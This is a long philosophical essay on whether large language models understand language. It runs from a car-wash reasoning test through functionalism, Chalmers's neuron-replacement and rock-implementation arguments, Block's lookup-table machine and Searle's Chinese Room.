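# Whether large language models can understand, and whether hardware or level of performance makes the difference

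## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program that runs on billions of adjustable numbers, trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs answer questions, write software and solve mathematics olympiad problems. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether LLMs understand what they read and write, or only produce the sort of text that someone who understood would produce. Some of the disagreement concerns facts about the models, but much of it is over what the word "understand" requires, and whether a machine's hardware or level of performance makes a difference.

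A convenient test case is a question from someone who wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *AI Roundtable Poll*, from Opper, a software company that collects answers from many models, records a reply from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The model chose driving, explaining that "Walking there yourself accomplishes nothing" while the dirty car stays at home.

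Did Claude Opus 4.8 understand the question? Its answer and its reason are both correct. But in another poll by Opper, Grok 4.3 and Claude Fable 5 chose walking, and one of them added that the owner could go on foot to drop off the keys. GPT-5.5 chose driving for the right reason in that poll, but in yet another Opper poll it chose walking, saying that this "aligns better with the goal of getting the car washed". The failure was common earlier in 2026, when 42 of the 53 models in Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* chose walking on a single run. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that an early post about the question drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, and that a recurring theme was that LLMs cannot infer the unstated conditions that people take for granted. The correct answers could equally be taken as evidence that some LLMs can.

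### How a large language model works

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each number into a vector, a long list of values that can encode the token's possible meanings, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model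 again. It usually picks with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce "drive" on one run and "walk" on the next.

The probabilities come from training. In the main phase, pretraining, the developers show the network a text, compare its predictions with the tokens that really follow, and adjust its numbers (the weights) to reduce the error. The average error is the pretraining loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

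Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it based on all the tokens before it. A token given a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a token given one in a hundred adds about 4.6. A lower sum is better. The formula has no terms for grammar, geography or cars, so if the network comes to encode anything about them, it does so because that lowered the loss.

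How much that might be is already disputed. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) recounts an argument by Ilya Sutskever, one of the main architects of today's models. Suppose that the text is a detective story and the next token is the culprit's name. To predict the name well, a model needs some grip on the facts, lies and motives in the story. Sutskever concludes that predicting well means understanding the reality behind the text. I think a critic would say the weak point is the step from "needs some grip" to "understands", which depends on how much grip a low average error requires.

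After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, then on feedback from human raters, who mark which outputs they prefer. They also give it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and reinforce whatever led to a correct result. Models trained this way write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each reasoning token becomes part of the input for later tokens, so the written text serves as scratch paper.

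These later phases matter to the argument because people often dismiss LLMs as "just autocomplete". Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts that the models predict next tokens but denies that this fully describes them. Feedback training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter. A deployed product may also connect the model to search engines or databases and feed the results back in. Lin cites a genomics system that used such tools and scored 0.83 on a test where models without them scored between 0.00 and 0.44. None of this proves that LLMs understand, but it means that the pretraining objective alone cannot rule out understanding.

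### What "understanding" can mean

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), recast the general question as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the thing to understand. Both need to be specified. S could be LLMs as a class, one trained model, or a model together with its tools and the person who prompts it. T could be English syntax, falling objects or a patient's anxiety, and a system might understand one of these but not another. Chen and colleagues distinguish two main families of account. On ability-based accounts, understanding something means being able to reliably make predictions, solve problems and answer "what if" questions about it. Model-based accounts instead require the right internal structure, typically a model that captures how the parts of the target depend on one another.

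Their example is a pair of programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured distances. EQUATION computes the distance from Newtonian physics:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right on one test and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance while the measurements include it. Someone who identifies understanding with the test score will conclude that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone with a model-based account will favour EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains a list of pairs. The two people could agree on every fact about both programs and still disagree about which understands better, because they disagree about whether a score is understanding or only evidence of it.

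Defenders of the ability-based account have a good reply, which is that the test should include new cases. If the table covers only whole seconds, then for 2.5 seconds EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing, so the ability-based account also favours EQUATION. AI researchers do roughly this in practice, treating failure on unfamiliar cases as a sign that understanding was missing. But to decide which new cases count, for example that 2.5 seconds is a fair test and a fall through honey is not, the tester needs some idea of the structure that a competent system should have captured. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the two accounts converge at this point.

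Model-based accounts face the problem that an internal model might have no effect on behaviour. Most people would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if that person constantly misapplied it, even if a scan showed the law encoded in the brain. Something similar seems to happen with the car wash question. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions in which numbers and procedural details distract from an impossible premise, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Of 12 models, the best avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The researchers selected questions that made a model fail, so the results do not show how often models fail in everyday use. They then went back to cases in which a model had noticed the problem but complied anyway. With the misleading task removed, the models could often state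 the relevant fact, so they had the knowledge in some form but it had not determined their answers. This evidence is weaker for cases in which a model noticed nothing. Where it does apply, the two kinds of account lead to different conclusions, because the model has the right information but lacks the reliable ability.

Some philosophers add further requirements to either account, such as the right history or the right experience. To illustrate the first, an AI therapist might have learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions, while a second Alex is so similar that sessions with him would have left the system in exactly the same internal state. If the therapist understands only the Alex it has met, that must be because of its past, since its internal state and abilities would be the same in either case. The experience requirement appears when a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter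 that she does not yet know what love is. She means that the girl has not experienced love, even if she knows how to use the word.

Accounts in the same family can reach different verdicts on LLMs. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that understanding requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to its target and supports reliable prediction. He argues that current systems often meet this standard, though their understanding is fragmented and falls short of the scientific ideal. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) also requires something internal, namely concepts that work like small scientific theories, but holds that the statistics of language are not enough to produce them. It allows that machines could acquire such concepts after further research. To check claims like these, researchers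 can look inside a model for features (patterns of activity that stand for concepts) and circuits (connected parts that together carry out a procedure).

Queloz and Beckmann offer a reason to care about understanding, which concerns how a mind is organised, as well as competence, which concerns behaviour. We usually see only a little of anyone's behaviour, mostly in routine conditions. They hypothesise that the concept of understanding became common because it helps people judge, from this limited evidence, who will remain competent in new situations. That also seems to be what most people want to know about an LLM.

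### Understanding and consciousness

Consciousness is subjective experience, such as seeing red or being in pain. It is easily confused with understanding, but whether a system is conscious is a separate question. In spring 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins gave Claude the text of his unpublished novel, and ThePrint's *Biologist Richard Dawkins experiments with Anthropic's Claude, says AI can be conscious* (2026) reports his astonishment at its level of understanding. *AI's Next Move Is Convincing Us Claude Has Feelings* (Olson, 2026) reports that after three days of conversation he believed Claude was conscious. To infer consciousness from understanding, he needs the further premise that nothing could respond so well to a novel without experiencing anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth replied that the chatbot "isn't conscious" and is "just all talk". Claude could lack consciousness, as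 Seth says, and still have understood the novel very well.

Philosophers debate whether some understanding needs consciousness. Chen and colleagues note that earlier writers tended to dismiss the idea, but some recent ones take it more seriously because imagining something seems to deepen one's grasp of it. For example, someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth may still understand the difference better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Lin holds that current models have functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but lack both human-like understanding and consciousness. Consciousness can also exist without understanding of a particular subject, since an animal can be in pain and understand nothing of arithmetic.

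### Substrate, simulation and three senses of "performance"

The *substrate* of a computation is the physical stuff it runs on, such as neurons, silicon chips or even units in a video game. *Functionalism* is the view that a state is mental because of what it does within a system, whatever the system is made of. A system is *Turing-complete* if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Any Turing-complete system could therefore, in principle, run an LLM and produce the same tokens, however odd its parts and however slow it was.

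To *simulate* something is to reproduce its form in a model, and to *instantiate* it is to have the thing itself. A computer that simulates a thunderstorm produces no rain, but one that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. Much of the argument about machines and minds is about whether understanding is more like addition, in that simulating it also instantiates it, or more like a storm.

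When people say that a model's performance makes the difference, they may mean any of three things. They may mean the speed of the hardware, which by itself changes when the tokens arrive and not which tokens they are. They may mean the size of the model and the amount of its training, which do change the tokens. Or they may mean its scores on tasks. These often rise together, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can come apart. In a test of programming tasks by the web-software project Ruby on Rails (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each solved 58 of 63 runs, at a median of 5.4 and 9.7 minutes per run. (Those times depend on how much text each model writes as well as on the hardware.)

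*The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" on the car wash question. Six models preferred walking, the wrong answer, on all six wordings of the question, with average odds ranging from about nine to one to nearly a million to one. The strength of this preference did not rise or fall steadily with model size, so a model's size has to be distinguished from its performance. This distinction will matter for claims about emergent abilities, which are abilities that larger or stronger models have, that smaller or weaker ones lack, and that the weaker models' scores did not predict.

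### An old and divided dispute

People attributed understanding to chatbots long before LLMs. ELIZA, a simple program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, convinced some of its users that it understood them, and researchers still call this tendency the Eliza effect. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a 2022 survey of active researchers in natural-language processing, the field that builds language software. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed that some generative model "trained only on text", given enough data and computing resources, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

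The wording set a low bar. It asked about possibility in principle and left "non-trivial" for each respondent to interpret, and still half of them refused. As a guide to opinion about current systems the survey is now history, since many leading models also process images and sound. The division has outlived it, though. "There's definitely no consensus," the researcher Keyon Vafa told the university's own paper in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, sets Geoffrey Hinton, who believes that LLMs understand language and can have experiences as humans do, against Yann LeCun, who has declared current systems less smart than a household cat. Both are pioneers of the neural networks in question. Nguyen thinks that such disputes often turn less on evidence than on differing assumptions about what understanding requires,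 and four positions account for most of those assumptions:

- Organisation is enough: a system understands if its internal states do the right work in the right arrangement, whatever its substrate.
- Physical make-up matters: running the right computation does not suffice, because understanding also depends on physical properties that brains have and computers may lack.
- Contact with the world matters: a system understands words only if they have grounding, a connection between a symbol and the thing in the world that it is about.
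- Researchers should measure behaviour and attribute nothing: experiments should report what an LLM does under stated conditions, without assuming that it has or lacks human-like attributes such as understanding.

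## The view that the right organisation is enough

Functionalists define a mental state by its role, which includes what causes it, how it combines with other states and what behaviour it leads to. The belief that a car wash cleans cars, for example, is whatever state arises from seeing or reading about car washes and, together with a wish for a clean car, leads someone to drive the car to one. On this view, a system that has enough such states, suitably connected, understands car washes.

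The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the view its computational form in the 1960s. His argument relied on multiple realisability, the idea that very different physical systems can be in the same kind of mental state. An octopus has a nervous system very unlike a human one, yet both seem able to feel pain. If pain were simply a certain state of human brain tissue, neither an octopus nor an alien with a different chemistry could have it. Putnam thought it more plausible that pain is a role that different tissues can fill. He modelled the role on a machine table, a list that gives a computer's next state for each combination of current state and input. As Ma and Kanai explain in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), a mental state in this early version is a position in such a table, whatever physical thing occupies it.

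Many scientists work as if something like this were true. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes how researchers extended the vocabulary of cognition from primates and birds to bees and octopuses, then to slime moulds, plants and bacteria, and asks whether computers come next. But using one word for a person and a slime mould does not prove that they share a mental state. *Aliens, Octopuses, and Robots, Again* argues that present evidence does not require every theory of cognition to allow for aliens and robots, though later discoveries might. Using the argument for LLMs in particular raises another problem, because someone who doubts that silicon can understand anything will not accept a robot as one of the examples.

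### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tried to get past this stand-off with a thought experiment. His subject was consciousness, in particular qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red. He describes a system's organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the inputs. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a silicon system with exactly the organisation of a conscious person has no experience at all. The argument then runs as follows:

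1. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to the same signals in the same way. The organisation does not change, so neither does the behaviour.
2. They replace the neighbouring neurons, and continue until the whole brain is silicon.
3. By assumption, the experience has gone by the end. Either it vanished at a single replacement or it faded along the way.
4. If it vanished, then swapping one neuron (or a few molecules inside it) turns a whole field of experience on or off. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
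5. If it faded, then somewhere in the middle is a person, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who sees a tepid pink and sincerely reports a bright red. Joe reasons perfectly well and nothing in him has malfunctioned, but he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
6. Both outcomes are hard to believe, so the silicon system probably had the experience all along.

In a second version, the person has a silicon backup for at most a tenth of the brain, and a switch that changes between the original circuit and the backup. If silicon changed the quality of experience, flipping the switch could change how an apple looks to the person from red to blue and back, and the person would notice nothing even while paying full attention. Chalmers says both versions are arguments from plausibility and fall short of proof.

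John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that computation suffices for a mind, imagined a different ending. The person goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that a belief must show up somewhere in how a system functions, even if it does not show up in behaviour, and that nothing in this system could support the person's new belief. The remaining neurons are in the same states as before and support the usual beliefs, and Searle surely does not want to say that the chips support the new one.

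This reply applies to understanding better than the rest of the argument does. Joe's case is absurd because he is so badly wrong about his own experience, but people are wrong about their own understanding all the time. Plenty of people think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to draw one. Drawing the bicycle exposes their mistake, but nothing would expose a mistake in the person whose brain had been replaced. That person would still explain jokes, notice bad arguments and correct misreadings, through the same internal steps as before. On both the ability-based and the model-based accounts of understanding, that person still understands. Someone who thinks that understanding requires experience needs Chalmers's full argument to reach the same conclusion. Someone who thinks that beliefs depend on biology as well as on functioning will reject the reply to Searle, because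 it assumes that beliefs don't depend on biology.

Even if the argument succeeds, it is about a silicon copy of a human brain, which no LLM is. It would answer the objection that LLMs run on chips, but it would not show that they have the right organisation or that chips could do a neuron's job. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen points out that Chalmers's principle is compatible with a world whose laws allow only neurons and similar cells to realise the organisation that consciousness needs. Chalmers accepts this. There would be no silicon minds in such a world.

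### Beliefs as a way to predict behaviour

Daniel Dennett's criterion for attributing beliefs requires much less knowledge of a system's internal workings. Someone playing against a chess computer cannot follow its circuits, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. For him, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does. He held that the strategy picks out real patterns in the system's behaviour, so he did not regard it as mere pretence.

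Dennett's standard is weaker than functionalism's, since it does not require any particular arrangement of parts. Two systems could be equally predictable from the beliefs and desires attributed to them and still work quite differently. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) examines whether beliefs and desires really explain what LLMs do or are only an elaborate metaphor. It sets a higher standard than Dennett's, requiring both internal representations and outputs stable enough that the pursuit of goals is the best explanation for them. GPT-5.5's answers to the car wash question would fail a test like this, because the model chose driving in one Opper poll and walking in another. Anyone who had credited it with a firm belief that the car must be at the car wash would have predicted only driving. This result concerns only one belief, though, and the same model may be very stable on other subjects.

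### The case for current models

Cappelen and Dever give the most ambitious defence of today's LLMs in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They hold that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs, desires and plans. They start from what they consider a simple observation, that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then add a series of links between mental capacities. Anything that understands English questions knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about the topic, and whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. Choosing actions to reach a goal is reasoning. Someone who accepts the observation and all the links has accepted that ChatGPT has nearly everything people usually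 mean by a mind. Cappelen and Dever leave out consciousness, which they consider too hard to treat in the same book.

Although this conclusion would suit a functionalist, Cappelen and Dever say they are not functionalists. They treat conversation as evidence of understanding and take no position on what understanding consists of. They give the analogy of a man found standing over a corpse with a knife. He could be innocent, but that possibility alone does not make it unreasonable to think he did it. They argue that thought experiments such as Searle's Chinese Room likewise show at most that conversation could be misleading evidence, and that a sceptic must also name a feature that understanding needs and show that LLMs lack it.

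They also reject two quick arguments against LLMs. One is that an LLM is "just autocomplete". They reply that a van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, but nobody concludes that it is just that. The other is that mistakes prove there is no mind. They reply that children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that children think. This seems right, so choosing to walk to the car wash does not show that a model understands nothing, though it can be good evidence that the model failed to understand that question.

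The opening observation is the weakest part of the argument, because it is what a sceptic denies. Cappelen and Dever answer that people are excellent at detecting minds. If pressed, they would put our accuracy at well over 99%, and they note that ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, fooled people only briefly. But that track record consists mostly of easy cases, such as people and refrigerators. Until recently almost everything that could hold a fluent conversation was a person, so people would have been just as accurate if they had treated fluency as the sign of a mind. That method would be useless on a machine trained to produce fluent text. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry and reply that audiences readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. This suggests that people do not judge by the body, but they could still be judging by how the creatures talk. *Chatbots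 Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical theories have anthropomorphic assumptions built into them. It also accepts that such assumptions influence people's judgements about chatbots, which is a reason not to treat those judgements as plain observations.

The essayist Andy Masley makes a more recent case in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026). He separates two things that people call consciousness: subjective experience, which he does not claim AI has, and access consciousness, which means that information is available to many parts of a system at once. He argues that thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness, and that where they do, they depend on access, which current models can replicate. He also thinks that refusing to use human words for machines can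 be as misleading as using them too freely, because it can imply that a machine lacks abilities it has. Only people and animals lifted things before there were forklifts, and "computer" was once a job title, but nobody now objects to saying that a forklift lifts or a laptop computes.

Masley's *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI* includes functionalism, and the forklift is a functionalist's example. A machine that raises a load has lifted it, because lifting is entirely a matter of what happens to the load. Someone who thinks understanding is not just a matter of results will agree about forklifts but remain unconvinced about LLMs. The example does show that a word's long association with living things is not by itself a reason to avoid applying it to a machine.

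### Right answers from a very large table

Some sceptics attribute the performance of LLMs to shallow pattern matching, as Millière and Buckner note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). The philosopher Ned Block described the most extreme form of such matching in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps choosing the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge types again, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on.

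Ned Block imagines a machine that can respond sensibly to anything a judge might type during an hour-long test, because its programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the brilliance of the play is the grandmasters' own. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

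Not everyone accepts this. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not of its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar holds that a system with an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's would have a mind whatever went on inside it. He is willing to accept conclusions about machines that most people would take as a sign that the argument had gone wrong.

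If Block is right, his machine refutes behaviourism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how a system behaves or would behave. A functionalist can agree with him, because functionalists also require the right internal states between input and output. Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists themselves accuse behaviourists of "liberalism", which means ascribing minds to things that have none. He also thinks it would be chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians just because they process information differently from people. He rules out only certain processes, such as looking up a stored reply.

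Could an LLM be such a table? Not literally. Block considers an objector who supposes that there are about $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The table would then need

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. This does not trouble Block, who needs the machine to be possible only in principle. But an LLM has to fit its billions of numbers on real hardware, so it must produce most of its replies in some other way. It does not follow that the other way deserves the name of understanding. Block also suggests a more practical machine that combines a modest number of stored conversations with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. People who call LLMs shallow pattern matchers presumably have something closer to this in mind, and counting the entries in a table does not refute them. For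 that, someone has to look at what the model computes.

### Does a rock run every program?

If internal organisation matters, as functionalists say, there has to be a fact about which organisation a system has. Putnam, who had by then turned against his own functionalist theory, argued in 1988 that there is no useful fact of this kind, because every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple type. Searle similarly claimed that his wall runs the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation. If they were right, a rock would have whatever organisation understanding requires.

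Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs Putnam's argument with a program that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation and gravity from a rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let $s_1$ to $s_7$ be the rock's states in the seven successive minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. If "A" is defined as "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and "B" as "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$", then in those seven minutes the rock goes through ABABABA, the sequence the program specifies.

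Chalmers's reply is easiest to see with a machine that responds to something. Suppose that A and B are the off and on states of a lamp with a button:

| Current state | Button | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A (off) | pressed | B (on) |
| B (on) | pressed | A (off) |
| A (off) | not pressed | A (off) |
| B (on) | not pressed | B (on) |

If someone presses the button every minute from 12:01 to 12:06, the lamp and the rock go through the same sequence. If nobody had pressed it at 12:04, the lamp would have stayed on, in state B, but the rock would still have moved from $s_4$ to $s_5$, which is labelled A. So the rock matches what the lamp did on this run but does not follow the lamp's table. Chalmers holds that a system implements a program only if it satisfies every row, including the rows that never come up on a particular run. This means the system must support counterfactuals, statements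 about what it would do if its state or input were different.

The requirement excludes the rock but still admits too many systems. Chalmers compares a program that answers "zero" to every number with one that works out whether the number is prime and then answers "zero" regardless. He proves that any system running the first program also counts as running the second, provided that it keeps a record of all its inputs and has a dial with enough positions. The records supply enough distinct physical states to label as steps in the calculation. This is a serious problem for functionalists. If adding an input record and a dial is enough to give a system a different organisation, then requiring the right organisation adds almost nothing to requiring the right behaviour, and Block's table might qualify as a mind after all.

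Chalmers therefore requires the states to have parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of values. The rules specify how each value depends on the others, and each value must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. A sham implementation now works only if every part records the state of every other part at every step. A sham with three parts triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times its original size. No real wall could implement WordStar in this way. Chalmers concedes that such giant shams remain logically possible and that his definition needs a further condition to exclude them, which he leaves to future work.

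Some critics, including Bishop in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, object to the reliance on counterfactuals. The difficulty, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) states it, is that computation depends on what could have happened, whereas consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. It would be odd if disconnecting an idle part of the brain could stop a headache. The difficulty is much smaller for understanding. Saying that someone understands long division implies something about how they would do sums they have not been given, so an account of understanding that ignored counterfactuals would leave out most of what it is meant to explain.

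### Which copies keep the organisation

The newest version of functionalism grew out of these objections. Ma and Kanai call it intrinsic computational functionalism. It holds that if consciousness is computational, it depends on organisation that a system has in its own right. They propose two tests for such organisation. It must exist whatever labels an observer uses, and it must show in how the system's parts respond when someone intervenes on them. For example, engineers may label a certain voltage "1", but the label does not determine whether that voltage opens the next gate in the circuit.

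Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, apply this to copies, using a machine with two internal values, $x$ and $y$, and an input $u$, all of which are 0 or 1:

$$x_{t+1} = y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t \oplus u_t$$

$\oplus$ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. The machine's output is $x$. If $x$ and $y$ both start at 0 and the inputs are 1 and then 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 1. If someone sets $y$ to 0 after the first step, the last output becomes 0.

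Kanai and Ma compare three ways to build a copy. The first has two registers that correspond to $x$ and $y$ and update each other. The second is "unfolded", with a separate component for each value at each time step, so that nothing is overwritten. The third is a table that lists the correct output for every series of inputs. For any run short enough for the unfolded copy to handle, all three produce the same outputs, but they respond differently to interference. Holding $y$ at 0 requires fixing only one register in the first copy, but a coordinated change to a whole row of components in the unfolded copy. The table has nothing that corresponds to $y$. Only the first copy keeps the original's organisation in full. Kanai and Ma leave it to particular theories to settle whether this difference matters for consciousness.

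The same comparison applies to LLMs, if understanding depends on organisation in the way that functionalists believe. Suppose that engineers copy a model part by part, so that every weight, every intermediate vector and every dependence between them has a counterpart. The copy has the original's organisation, so a functionalist should say that it understands whatever the original understood, whatever its parts are made of. Now suppose that the engineers train a different network until it gives the same answers. Its organisation might be similar to the original's or very different, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which. A different organisation need not mean a lack of understanding, as Block's Martians show, but even if the original understood, it would take a separate argument to show that the new network does too.

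It is hard to say what counts as a part of a computer, because chips reuse the same circuits for different pieces of a network and software puts values wherever memory is free. Chalmers noticed that this conflicts with his requirement that each value have a separate region, and he suggested loosening the requirement. Functionalists need to loosen it in some way. Otherwise an LLM in an ordinary data centre might not have the organisation that its own program describes, in which case a copy would have no such organisation to preserve.

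Block would probably reject even a perfect part-by-part copy if it were a simulation. He imagines a computer that tracks every particle in a philosopher's body to work out what the philosopher would type. He thinks this computer is only calculating trajectories, not doing philosophy. Kanai and Ma answer similar doubts about consciousness by arguing that calling something a simulation does not settle whether it is conscious. Anyone can identify what a simulated storm lacks, they say, and someone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious should likewise identify the structure it fails to reproduce. Kanai and Ma do not claim that every such structure is computational, and they allow that a digital copy may fail if consciousness depends on the brain's chemistry or electromagnetic fields.

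## The view that understanding needs the right physical make-up

Perhaps understanding, like consciousness, depends on the brain's chemistry. John Searle thought so, and his best-known argument was about understanding. In the 1970s Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story never says so, because it contained general information about restaurants. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) had no objection to using such programs to study the mind, which he called weak AI. He objected to strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand it.

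### The Chinese Room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that someone has locked him in a room.

1. He receives two batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols in one to the symbols in the other by their shapes.
2. He receives a third batch, with more rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
3. The people outside call the first batch a script (the background information), the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. They call the rules the program. He knows none of this.
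4. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers match a native speaker's.
5. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

To a reader outside the room, Searle's answers in English and Chinese are equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks in the Chinese case, so it understands nothing either.

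Searle says that the details of Schank's program don't matter, and his Chinese room can be adapted to an LLM. Someone could give him the number for each token, the model's billions of weights and instructions for the arithmetic. Given enough time, he could write out a sensible Chinese reply without learning what it was about. So the fact that LLMs learn their weights from text, while Schank's programmers wrote their scripts by hand, doesn't answer Searle's argument.

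The reasoning behind the example has a short formal version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls Searle's "derivation from axioms":

- Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols by their shape alone.
- Minds have content. The belief that it is raining is about rain. (Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*.)
- Form does not suffice for content.
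- Therefore, running a program does not suffice for having a mind.

The Chinese room is meant to show that form is not enough for content. A functionalist might first ask what "program" means here, since nobody thinks a printed program on a shelf understands anything, and functionalists are talking about physical systems that run one. Searle answers that strong AI makes the physical side irrelevant, because the same program can run on almost anything, such as a computer Joseph Weizenbaum described that is built from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

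Searle thought that machines can think, though he is often read as denying it. Brains are machines, he said, and they think, so an artificial brain with neurons sufficiently like ours would think too. Martians might also think with a different chemistry. He regarded this as an empirical question, like whether anything other than chlorophyll can do photosynthesis. He required that a machine have the same causal powers as a brain, meaning the same capacity to produce understanding. Some critics replied that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever powers turned out to be needed. Searle did not object, but he said this reply gave up the claim that running a program is enough.

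This leaves a gap when the Chinese room argument is applied to actual computers. If the argument works, it shows that a program is not enough for understanding. To conclude that a particular computer understands nothing, Searle also needs the premise that its hardware contributes nothing relevant. He thinks stones and water pipes are obviously the wrong kind of stuff, and he says a programmed computer has zero understanding. But by his own standard, whether silicon has the right powers should be an empirical question, just as it is for the Martians' brains.

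### Three replies

When Searle presented the example to AI researchers, he heard the *systems reply* at Berkeley. It holds that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he would still understand no Chinese, so neither would the system. Someone might object that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

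Having the man memorise the rules helps Searle less than he supposes. He infers that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does, and inferences of this kind can fail. A Mac can simulate a Windows PC, and the simulated PC can open programs that the Mac's own operating system can't, even though the simulation runs entirely inside the Mac. When Searle describes what the Chinese subsystem knows, he is actually describing what the man knows about the symbols. But he is right that good answers alone can't establish that the system understands, since the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough. Making progress would require examining the process the man carries out. On a model-based account of understanding, it matters whether anything in that process keeps track of who ordered what and whether they paid.

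Searle adds that the systems reply implies that stomachs have minds, because a stomach also takes things in, transforms them and can be described as running some program. But functionalists never claimed that running just any program is enough for a mind, and they can use Chalmers's answer to the triviality argument to deny that a stomach runs a program for conversing in Chinese.

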